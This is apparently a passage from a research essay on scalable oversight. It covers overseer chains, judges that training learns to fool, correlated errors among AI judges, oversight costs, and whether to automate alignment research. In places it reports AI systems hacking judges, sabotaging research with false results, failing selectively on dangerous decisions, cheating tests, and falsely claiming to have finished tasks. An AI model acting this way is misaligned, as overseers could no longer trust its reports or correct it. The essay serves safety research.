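In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to scoring a protocol by the judge's accuracy, because a judge who simply believes an honest model scores well without any oversight. They instead measure how much more reward an agent gets for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. In their trial, the advantage of arguing for the truth was larger with more persuasive debaters, while consultancy showed no clear trend. This agrees with the debate result above, but the trial used only 100 school mathematics questions and one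 judge model.

### How many overseers to chain

If a 400-point gap is too wide, a developer could try to cross it in smaller steps. Each model, once trusted, would oversee a slightly stronger one, as in amplification and recursive reward modelling.

Let *D* be the gap in general ability between the original overseer and the final model. Let *A* be the overseer's built-in advantage, meaning the points by which it would lead if both sides had the same general ability. Assume that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on either side. With *n* equal steps, each overseer trails by *D*/*n* − *A* points. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is

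*p*(*n*) = [1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *A*)/400)]^(−*n*).

In one of Engels and colleagues' examples, the final model is 500 points ahead in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game, so *A* is 200. With a single step, the overseer trails by 300 points and succeeds 15.1% of the time. With two steps, each overseer trails by only 50 points and succeeds 42.9% of the time, and both succeed 18.4% of the time. With three steps, each overseer is slightly ahead, but the chance that all three succeed falls to 16.4%. Two steps are therefore best, but they improve on a single step by only 3.3 percentage points.

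The table uses the same formula and the same 500-point gap to show what happens with other built-in advantages.

| Steps | No advantage (*A* = 0) | *A* = 200 | *A* = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 18.4% | 77.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 16.4% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13.5% | 77.8% |

Extra compute can make the chain longer, but chaining helps only when checking is easier than evading the check. Otherwise, it makes oversight worse. The formula also overestimates the chance of success because it treats the steps as independent, even though an overseer that approves a subtly flawed successor leaves the next check to that successor.

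Even a reliable oversight chain may not be enough if developers have to use it repeatedly. If each use succeeds 99% of the time, a failure is permanent, and developers must oversee a new model every month, the chance of avoiding failure drops to one half after 69 months.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

In Engels and colleagues' model, success depends on the difference between the overseer and the overseen. Wang, whose judges that approved wrong arithmetic were described in the opening section, tested whether the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the policy. Most experiments can't separate the two, because weakening the judge also narrows its lead. Kenton and colleagues' finding that a weakened judge is easier to exploit fits either explanation.

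Wang compared pairs of cases in which the smaller judge had the larger size advantage relative to the policy it oversaw. In the first pair, a 3-billion-parameter judge oversaw a policy about a sixth of its size, and a 7-billion-parameter judge oversaw a policy about a fifth of its size. If this relative advantage determined how long a judge took to be fooled, the smaller judge should have taken at least as long. But its rate of approving wrong answers had risen halfway from the starting level to 100% after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the larger judge. In the second pair, the smaller judge reached this halfway point at 19 steps and the larger judge at 37.

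Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69). How deeply a judge was fooled correlated more weakly with the size of its lead (−0.30), and that correlation could easily be chance. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the explanations statistically, and Wang doesn't claim to have separated them.

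If the judge's quality is what matters, oversight doesn't have to scale in proportion to the policy, and a developer can gain a lot just by improving the judge. But these experiments barely test the case scalable oversight is meant for, where the judge is less capable than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it could solve almost as many of the problems. Stronger policies might also find errors that these small ones never tried.

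### Producing an answer and checking it

Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Wang's results cast some doubt on this, since even the best judge came to approve about half of the wrong answers to school arithmetic. But those judges had to reply yes or no without writing out any working, so the results show only that quick checking is unreliable.

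In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that reason at length notice flawed reasoning in mathematics solutions. They took correct solutions and kept the final answer, but shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, made the argument circular, or deleted from the problem a fact that the solution relied on. The models graded each solution, and any grade below full marks counted as noticing the flaw.

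All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they were much worse at grading the damaged solutions. OpenAI's o1 detected 25% of the flaws, GPT-5 detected 52%, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, detected 83%. The 195 people tested on easier problems were 81% accurate at solving and 75% accurate at grading, and grading took them less time. The models, by contrast, wrote more when grading damaged solutions than when solving problems.

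The models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and overlooked or explained away the bad reasoning. In one circular solution, a man must own 20 trucks because 20 was the number he had to own. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. When Sun and colleagues replaced the internal signals for the right answer with those for a wrong one in four open models, more than half of the mistaken approvals became rejections.

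This bias does no harm when a judge marks only final answers, because the answers were right. It matters when a developer wants to rely on a model's explanations, or when the policy is stronger than the judge. A judge that checks by solving the problem again has no solution to compare against if it can't solve the problem. The AI checker of the liver report would be in that position if it couldn't do the analysis itself.

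Checking an answer is not necessarily easier for a model than producing one, even when it is for a person. The difficulty depends on what the model has learned and on the form of the answer, and the form is why Lean proofs are so easy to check. The improvement from o1 to Fable 5 suggests that checking informal reasoning is limited by model capability, and that training models to evaluate could narrow the gap further.

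### When more judges add almost nothing

A developer with an unreliable judge might use spare compute to run several judges and take the majority verdict. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The majority would be right only 80% of the time if the judges all made the same mistakes.

Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The average of *k* independent votes has 1/*k* of the variance of one vote. With correlated errors, the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k* of one vote's, which is what this many independent votes would give:

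effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/ρ and can never exceed it.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the same model for a verdict several times. For models in the Qwen3 family, the correlation between verdicts was 0.944 to 0.972, so five verdicts were worth at most 1.05 independent votes. The smallest model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. At a correlation of 0.95, their method for predicting such results gives the five judges in the 80% example an accuracy of 80%, the same as for one judge. Each judge is nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on the rest, and asking again doesn't change which questions it gets right.

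Using different models helps, but less than hoped. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) assembled nine judges from seven model families to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

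*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an even higher correlation among three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one test, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Limit with any number of such judges |
|---|---|---|---|
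| 5 copies of a Qwen3 model | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 5 copies of a MiniMax model | 0.66 to 0.71 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 leading and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Weak judges add errors as well as independent votes. The mixed panel in the last row had the most independent information, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

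Shared errors may become a bigger problem as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The judge may also share errors with the policy it evaluates. Goel and colleagues showed that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family above a Llama model that had answered more of the questions correctly.

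Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper models built for making decisions and found that they made mistakes largely on the same cases as language models. Voting worked in the million-step puzzle because a small model's mistakes on single moves rarely coincided. For harder judgments, a developer would have to measure how correlated the judges' errors are, using questions with known answers, before paying for a panel.

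### Verification that does improve with compute

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from a large panel of verifiers. Its system, Weaver, combines scores from 33 imperfect verifiers to choose among 100 answers that a language model wrote to each question. On four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, the model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer raised this to 72.2%, and choosing the answer Weaver ranked highest raised it to 87.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 91.9%.

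Weaver gives more weight to better verifiers, and it estimates their quality mostly from how often they agree. A simplified case shows how. Suppose each verifier is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and their errors are independent. If two verifiers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and agree on a share *a* of answers, then

2*a* − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknowns, which can be solved without an answer key. Suppose Ann and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cal 66%, and Ben and Cal 62%. If all three do better than guessing, Ann must be right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 70%.

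The independence assumption is a weakness here too. Suppose Ben and Cal share a blind spot and agree 80% of the time, while everything else stays the same. The equations now give estimated accuracies of 75% for Ann, 97% for Ben and 82% for Cal, so Ann, the best verifier, ranks last. Weaver did well despite some shared errors, but adding more verifiers brought smaller and smaller gains.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) explains when repeated judging can work. Suppose a judge comparing a good answer with a bad one prefers the good one with probability ½ + σ. After *r* independent comparisons, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most *e*^(−2*r*σ²). Enough comparisons will therefore make the majority reliable for any positive σ, but more comparisons don't help if σ is zero.

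On a set of real programming tasks, letting the judge see more of the surrounding code raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09. By the formula, this reduces the number of comparisons needed for 99% confidence from about 1,440 to 285, roughly a fivefold drop. Repeated verdicts from one model are rarely independent, so the advantage of better evidence over more verdicts is probably larger than that. For the pharmacologist, giving one checker the original dosage tables would likely help more than hiring four more checkers who see only the report.

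Weaver and these programming experiments all selected among answers from a model that was not learning from the judge. In training, the policy would adapt to the panel's shared blind spots. Saad-Falcon and colleagues leave training with Weaver to future work, so its success shows that more compute can improve selection, but does not yet show that the resulting reward would resist hacking.

### What oversight adds to the bill

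Even if extra computation makes oversight work, somebody has to pay for it, and a competitor can save money by doing without. Published figures for training with a judge vary widely:

- A learned reward model added 8% to the time per training step in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026).
- A language-model judge added 33% to training time in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). It also needed a fifth processor alongside the original four, so the total processor time rose by about 66%.
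- Checking proofs in Lean took 200 seconds per step early in the training described in *JURY-RL* (2026), on top of 100 seconds for everything else. The cost fell later in the run.
- A run with a large judge took 240 processor-hours in *DecomposeRL* (2026). Small specialised judges cut this to 48, plus 24 hours to train them once, and accuracy fell by only half a point.

Cheap judges are good enough for some purposes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports large savings on medical questions, whichever of three top models did the final grading. But the final graders were also language models, so the comparison could miss any error they share with the cheap judge. Accuracy costs more on hard cases. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, found that Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the hard cases and cost about $100 for one pass through the full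 test. The best judge costing under $3 was right on 57.0%. This difference in cost matters because a training run may need millions of verdicts.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million without oversight, and the amount of training a dollar buys triples every year. A developer with a fixed budget who pays for oversight has less to spend on training the policy, and has to wait for prices to fall before matching a rival who doesn't pay for oversight.

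| Oversight multiplies training cost by | Cost of the same run | Share of a fixed budget left for the policy | Delay behind the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $120 million | 83% | 2 months |
| 2 | $200 million | 50% | 8 months |
| 10 | $1 billion | 10% | 25 months |

If oversight multiplied a developer's costs by 1.2, many developers would adopt it voluntarily, because a reward that is harder to hack, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' debate training, also makes a better product. If it doubled costs, a developer with a year's lead could accept the delay, but one in a close race would probably do so only if customers, insurers or regulators insisted. If it multiplied costs by 10, hardly any developers would adopt it unless a rule requiring it also bound their competitors, including those in other countries, or a government covered the cost.

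Spending more compute on the judge may increase the total for the whole run by less than it first appears. If the stage that uses the judge accounts for a fifth of the run's compute, making that stage use ten times as much multiplies the total by 2.8. Developers can also reduce the compute needed by distilling a panel of judges into one small judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate Weaver's verdicts. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less compute for verification. Distillation would also copy the panel's blind spots.

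A company with the resources for oversight may still skip checks to save money or time, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company achieves. A regulator could require developers to spend a minimum share of compute on oversight, but a company could meet that rule by running a hundred copies of one judge and get little more than one independent vote. The regulator would do better to cap the rate of false approvals and have outsiders measure that rate on tasks with known answers, after the overseen model has trained against the judge.

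## How to decide which proposals to revisit

A research group with money for one or two projects can't try every old proposal at full scale. It can rule many of them out for much less by taking five steps in order:

1. Write down what the proposal would achieve with unlimited resources.
2. List the assumptions behind that claim.
3. Find the assumption that failed when people last tried the proposal.
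4. Estimate what the missing resource costs and how fast the price is falling.
5. Run the cheapest experiment that can tell a shortage from a flaw.

The first four steps take a few people a few weeks of reading and argument. The experiment can take months, so it comes last.

### What unlimited resources would achieve

If the group is considering debate as a way to train a model to write honest safety reports, it should state what the training would achieve with enough resources before estimating how much it needs. For example, the statement might be that the model answers 99.9% of questions correctly. UK AISI's alignment team calls a proof of such a statement an asymptotic guarantee. It shows that the system will meet its specification given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team's May 2025 research agenda relies on these guarantees partly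 because experiments on current models may reveal too little about future ones.

The agenda keeps Irving's division of work, in which theorists study the limit and experimenters check its conditions, and adds engineers to make the method efficient enough to use. Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, defended the theoretical part in an August 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system yet, but theorists can model one mathematically and ask which oversight methods would work on it. He said nobody could yet prove, even in such a toy model, that the methods companies use would work.

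A guarantee that a model is right 99.9% of the time doesn't limit which decisions it gets wrong. Suppose the model makes a million decisions, 100 of which could lead to disaster. It will get about 1,000 wrong. If the errors are random, there is about a 10% chance that any of them fall on the dangerous decisions, but if the model can choose where to fail, it can fail on all 100. In a 2025 talk described in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving said we don't know whether alignment is a security problem, with the model as the adversary, or a search for training conditions that lead to good behaviour. If alignment is a security problem, a small error rate is much less reassuring.

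### The assumptions, and the one that failed

The talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* recommends starting from one use of the AI system, choosing a method, and then asking what else must be true for that use to be safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), discussed earlier, does this for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims, each of which could fail differently.

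| Claim | How it could be false | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Training taught the model to play the debate game well | The model avoided trying some strategies, so training never corrected them | Ways to detect or prevent the avoidance |
| Playing well means giving correct answers | A false argument is too complicated for anyone to refute | Different rules |
| The model behaves the same way in use | Real tasks differ from training tasks | Continued training on real tasks |
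| Being right most of the time is safe enough | A single wrong answer can cause a disaster | Using the model only where many answers can be averaged |

An assumption can be as hard to define as the whole alignment problem. One reader of UK AISI's agenda raised this concern about "systematic human error", since a detailed enough account of human judgment might make every error look systematic. The team replied that it would make a narrower assumption, that people are wrong on some unknown small share of questions, and design the debate to check whether errors in the worst possible places could reverse the answer. If they could, the system would report that it is uncertain. This is still a big assumption about people, but someone could at least try to estimate the share of wrong answers.

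Finding the assumption that failed requires reading a full account of the experiments, since the summary people remember may leave it out. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Beth Barnes's experiments at OpenAI quickly cycled through finding a flaw in the debate rules, fixing it and trying again, until obfuscated arguments stopped them. People played all the parts, so cheaper computation would not have helped. Irving also said that current AI debaters become much less accurate after a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours over dozens of points. If a long debate between models fails in 2026, the models may be too weak for it. Both results could be summarized as "debate didn't work", but only the second is a reason to try again with a better model.

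### What the missing resource costs

If a proposal needs *N* times more of a resource than a research group can afford, and the price falls by a factor of *g* every year, the group has to wait log *N* / log *g* years. If the price falls to a third every year, a 30-fold shortage lasts about three years and a million-fold shortage lasts nearly 13. This assumes the amount needed stays fixed. When it grows with the strength of the policy, as it often does in oversight, the wait can be much longer or never end.

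Somebody else may also be about to pay for the missing resource, as ARIA found with specialised proof-writing AI.

Skilled labour is harder to price than computation because its price depends on how much of the work AI can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, for the evaluation organisation METR) reports that the relevant AI abilities are also getting harder to measure. The group should therefore estimate the cost of an expert-year of work in 2028 as a wide range and revise it every few months.

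### An experiment that separates a shortage from a flaw

The group can often supply the missing resource artificially on a small problem, and if the method still fails there, the shortage was not the only problem. If compute is short, the group can choose a problem small enough to check completely, as Gross and colleagues did with lists of four numbers. If the critic is not capable enough, the group can give it the answer key or ask an expert to act as the critic. If expert time is short, the group can give a few judges all the time they want on a few cases.

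These experiments need questions with known answers that the overseer can't easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two sources. One is work that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. For instance, a family doctor could assess liver reports with an AI system's help, and researchers could compare the doctor's verdicts with those of liver specialists. The other is finished research whose results came out after the model's training cutoff.

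UK AISI warns that tasks people can check may also be unusually easy for alignment methods, so success on them is weaker evidence than failure. For example, a method that can't help a family doctor with a report that specialists find straightforward is unlikely to help specialists with a report that nobody understands.

Irving gives an example of how a small experiment can expose a problem that matters for much stronger systems. A Go program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. The fixed opponent is like a judge that the policy has surpassed, and the losses to the stronger opponent reveal the problem.

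### Four measurements that can reveal a floor

Suppose the group measures how often a checker approves wrong answers, and multiplies the checker's compute by ten each time. These numbers are invented.

| Compute | Error of method A | Error of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 3.75% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.9% | 11.3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.9% | 10.6% |

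Every tenfold increase halves method A's error, so the measurements show no sign of a floor. Method B's error falls by 10 percentage points, then 5, then 2.5. If the improvements keep halving, further gains will total only 2.5 points, and the error will level off at 10%.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Assume that each step removes a constant fraction of the error above a floor *F*. Three successive errors *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ then satisfy (*e*₂ − *F*)² = (*e*₁ − *F*)(*e*₃ − *F*), which gives

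*F* = (*e*₁*e*₃ − *e*₂²) / (*e*₁ + *e*₃ − 2*e*₂).

This is (20 × 12.5 − 15²) / (20 + 12.5 − 30) = 10% for the last three measurements of method B, and 0 for method A.

The estimated floor is very sensitive to noise. With 400 test questions, a true error rate of 12.5% could easily be measured as 11% or 14%. At 11%, the formula gives −5%, meaning no floor, and at 14% it gives nearly 14%. With 12,000 questions, the measured rate is typically off by about 0.3 percentage points, which puts the estimated floor at roughly 9% to 11% even if the other two measurements are exact. A floor test can therefore need far more labelled questions than an ordinary comparison of two methods.

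Mistakes in the answer key can also look like an error floor. If 10% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, a perfect checker will approve them and appear to have a 10% error rate. Once the group has ruled this out, it can repeat the measurements with a stronger critic, then with more expert help, and see which change lowers the floor.

### When a stronger policy breaks the trend

These forecasts assume that the policy keeps making the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose more compute helps a checker catch careless mistakes, but the checker always misses half of the mistakes designed to get past it. If today's policy makes only careless mistakes, the error might fall just as it does for method A. A stronger policy that learns what the checker misses could push the error up to 50%, and the earlier measurements would not have shown that this could happen.

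Irving expects some shift of this kind as models pass human level, partly because of an experience at DeepMind in about 2022. The team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without racist remarks. They then taught it to write poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that much more capable models may generalise better, but thinks developers are relying on this too heavily.

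The group can look for such a shift by repeating the floor test against several increasingly strong policies, each trained against the checker. If the estimated floor rises from 0% to 2% to 5%, the group should expect worse from the next policy, even if more compute helps against each one. Another approach, from UK AISI's agenda, is to have one team train bad goals into a model, have a second team apply the alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and then measure how much bad behaviour remains. This gives an early look at a hostile policy, but only at the kinds of hostility the first team could think of and produce.

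### Whether to test now or wait

Four rough numbers are enough for a simple decision:

- *p* is the chance that the limit has lifted.
- *V* is what the working method would be worth.
- *K* is the cost of the test.
- *W* is the value lost if a working method arrives a year later.

A test is worth running at some point if *pV* is greater than *K*. Whether to run it now depends on *W*. If the limit has lifted, testing now instead of next year gains *W*. If it hasn't, the group has spent *K* and will have to pay for another test later. Assuming that the test costs the same next year and always gives the right answer, the group should test now if

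*pW* > (1 − *p*)*K*.

The table applies this to two proposals, using invented figures. One is to add an AI critic to the review of research reports, and the other is to prove a safety property for an entire large language model.

| | Critic for research reports | Proof about a whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the limit has lifted, *p* | 30% | 1% |
| Value if it has, *V* | $50 million | $1 billion |
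| Cost of the test, *K* | $1 million | $5 million |
| Cost of waiting a year, *W* | $10 million | $45 million |
| Expected value of a test, *pV* − *K* | $14 million | $5 million |
| Expected gain from testing now, *pW* | $3 million | $0.45 million |
| Expected waste from testing now, (1 − *p*)*K* | $0.7 million | $4.95 million |
| Decision | Test now | Wait |

Both tests are worth more than they cost, but the group should wait to run the second. Meanwhile, it can follow the annual verification competition for free to see whether the tools are getting close.

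Nobody knows *p* accurately, so it helps to calculate the value at which the decision changes, *K*/(*W* + *K*). For the critic it is about 9%, so the group should test now even if its 30% estimate is much too high. For the proof it is 10%, ten times the group's estimate. A cheaper test would do more to change the decision about the proof than a better estimate would. If a $50,000 experiment on part of a model could settle the question equally well, the threshold would fall to about 0.1% and the group should run the experiment immediately.

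The rule overstates the waste when a failed test reveals a permanent flaw, because nobody has to run that test again. It also treats a failure as reliable, but a poorly designed test can miss a real improvement. An exact repeat of the 2025 Lean test would have missed one.

### Problems that scaling will solve anyway

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) would choose differently. In *Safetywashing*, they argue that safety research should focus on problems that greater capability alone won't fix. They worry that developers can otherwise present ordinary capability progress as safety progress.

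Their method for finding such problems has three steps. First, they collect many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combine them into one capabilities score using the weighted mix that best captures how the models differ. Next, they score the same models on a safety benchmark. Finally, they rank the models on each score and calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. If there are no ties, this is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 80%.

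Two common tests of how well chat models satisfy human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with capability. Tests of capability had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these "alignment" scores were about as closely related to capability as capability tests were to one another. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. They also found that intuition poorly predicted which benchmarks would have low correlations.

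This criterion doesn't rule out every proposal that improves with more compute or stronger models, because such a proposal may still need someone to build it. Suppose a new generation of models reduces a plain judge's error from 30% to 10%, and the error of a judge with a critic from 24% to 4%. Both errors fall as models improve, but in each generation the critic removes six percentage points of error that scaling alone would not. If that gap were closing, the group could leave the problem to the AI companies. The useful comparison is therefore between the proposal and what developers would do without it.

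Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. A high correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems when the danger comes from future models. The 26 chat models they studied were far less capable than those of 2026, and we can infer little about models that can deceive an evaluator from a trend among models that can't.

### Preparing before the models arrive

Others would start work before a problem appears. In August 2026 Irving thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. If that is right and a method takes two years to develop, a group that waits for clear evidence of the problem will finish too late. In the value calculation, *W* therefore rises steeply as the deadline approaches.

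Early work also makes it possible to use methods that look too slow today. Irving expects that alignment algorithms that work may be slower than those that don't, and that governments might impose a short pause before companies train a particularly dangerous model. During such a pause, developers could use a method that slows training by a factor of 2 to 10, but only if someone had already built it.

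People who prepare for future models have to guess what those models will be like. Resolution, the research organisation Irving co-founded, spreads this risk across learning theory, complexity theory, scalable oversight, the personas that models adopt, agent foundations and philosophy, and doesn't need every one to succeed. If six projects each have an independent 15% chance of working, there is a 62% chance that at least one works. If all six depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as low as 15%. A group choosing its second project should therefore give extra weight to proposals that would fail for different reasons from the first.

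### AI agents as research labour

The newest resource is AI that can do the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much of this work the company's coding agents had taken over. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates, which cover only tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
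|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | not given | 25% (August to October) |

The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise isn't a pure measure of capability. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI also says humans remain central to AI development.

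How much labour this saves depends on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, agents succeed 46% of the time, and the person checks every result and redoes the failures. If a check takes 15 minutes, the average task takes 1.9 hours of human time, a saving of more than a third. If a check takes as long as the task, the average rises to 4.6 hours, longer than doing the task without agents.

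Agents can already do alignment work when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. With about 2,400 examples, the trained model scored close to the released model. The experiment measured only those ten faults, so it does not show that the model was equally safe in other respects.

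For a group deciding what to revisit, cheap research labour mainly lowers *K*, the cost of the test. If agents cut the cost of testing whole-model proofs from $5 million to $500,000, the threshold for testing now would fall from 10% to about 1.1%. That is just above the group's estimate of 1%, so a few more months of progress could change the decision.

### The case for automating alignment research

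In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people should aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building a safe superintelligence may require an enormous amount of research in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. Building an AI alignment researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and people might manage it even if they couldn't build the superintelligence alone. They would then have far more help with the remaining research.

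Waiting to revisit a proposal is also dangerous if AI speeds up other research first. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Carlsmith lists several ways the plan could fail. The AI might sabotage the work, there might be too few examples of good alignment research to train on, or companies might not devote enough time and computation to the work. Even a capable AI that isn't trying to sabotage anything might produce poor research because nobody can evaluate its research well enough to train it.

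Experiments and formal proofs are easier to evaluate than conceptual research, because others can repeat an experiment and a program can check a proof. Evaluating conceptual research, such as an argument that a definition of honesty is the right one, depends mostly on people thinking it through. Carlsmith would automate experiments and formal work first, then use them to improve oversight, interpretability and the detection of sabotage, which would help people evaluate conceptual work. Irving wants to automate theory early because a checked proof provides a clean reward for training. But a proof checker can't test whether the theorem addresses the right question, so some conceptual judgment is necessary from the start.

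### Telling good research from convincing bad research

Critics reply that far more alignment proposals look good than are good. Suppose an agent writes 100 proposals, of which 10 are sound. A reviewer who approves 90% of the sound proposals and 30% of the unsound ones will approve 36, of which 9 are sound. If training the agent on the reviewer's approval then makes its unsound proposals as convincing as its sound ones, the reviewer will approve 90 out of 100, and still only 9 of those will be sound. Generating more proposals of the same quality would give the reviewer more to read without raising the share of approved proposals that are sound.

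One answer is that the argument seems to prove too much, because human proposals can also be convincing and wrong, yet people make progress. They judge a colleague's proposal partly by what they know about how the colleague works and whether the colleague is trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation and thinks it will be important for AI too. But people know much less about how an AI system reaches its conclusions, and training on approval rewards it for looking convincing, an incentive that an honest colleague mostly lacks.

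Another answer is to review more carefully. In the example, a month-long review with well-informed critics might let through only 1% of the bad proposals, which would make about 91% of the approved ones sound. Fooling the reviewer may be easier than doing good work when the review is short, but harder when it is long. Cryptography offers some support for this, since experts generally find it easier to recognise a good cipher than to invent one. But they acquired that skill over decades of discovering attacks, and alignment researchers may not have that long.

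Bowkis and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research. They note that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors today, but training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that people miss. AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model that it is being tested. In most sciences later work corrects such errors, but in alignment research the correction might come after a company has deployed a dangerous model.

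Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous because it secretly pursues its own goals. Ten AI-written papers then all report no sign of this. Each would always report no sign for a safe model, and would wrongly do so for a dangerous one 30% of the time. If the papers' errors are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1 in 680,000. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, they will all report no sign whether or not the model is dangerous. The chance then falls only to about 1 in 80, even though the papers look the same as before.

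Bowkis and colleagues doubt that current forms of debate or amplification can handle this. Someone still has to judge how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one, and existing protocols have no good way to combine probability estimates whose errors are correlated. Like the older proposals, automated alignment research therefore has a known weak assumption that cheaper labour doesn't fix.

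They also propose some tests of that assumption that would require fairly few resources. In one, a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. This would directly measure how often convincing but flawed work gets through each kind of review. In another, an agent replaces a large body of research with a few new studies, and a separate agent tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. If it can, people could check the few studies closely and would have fewer related errors to untangle.
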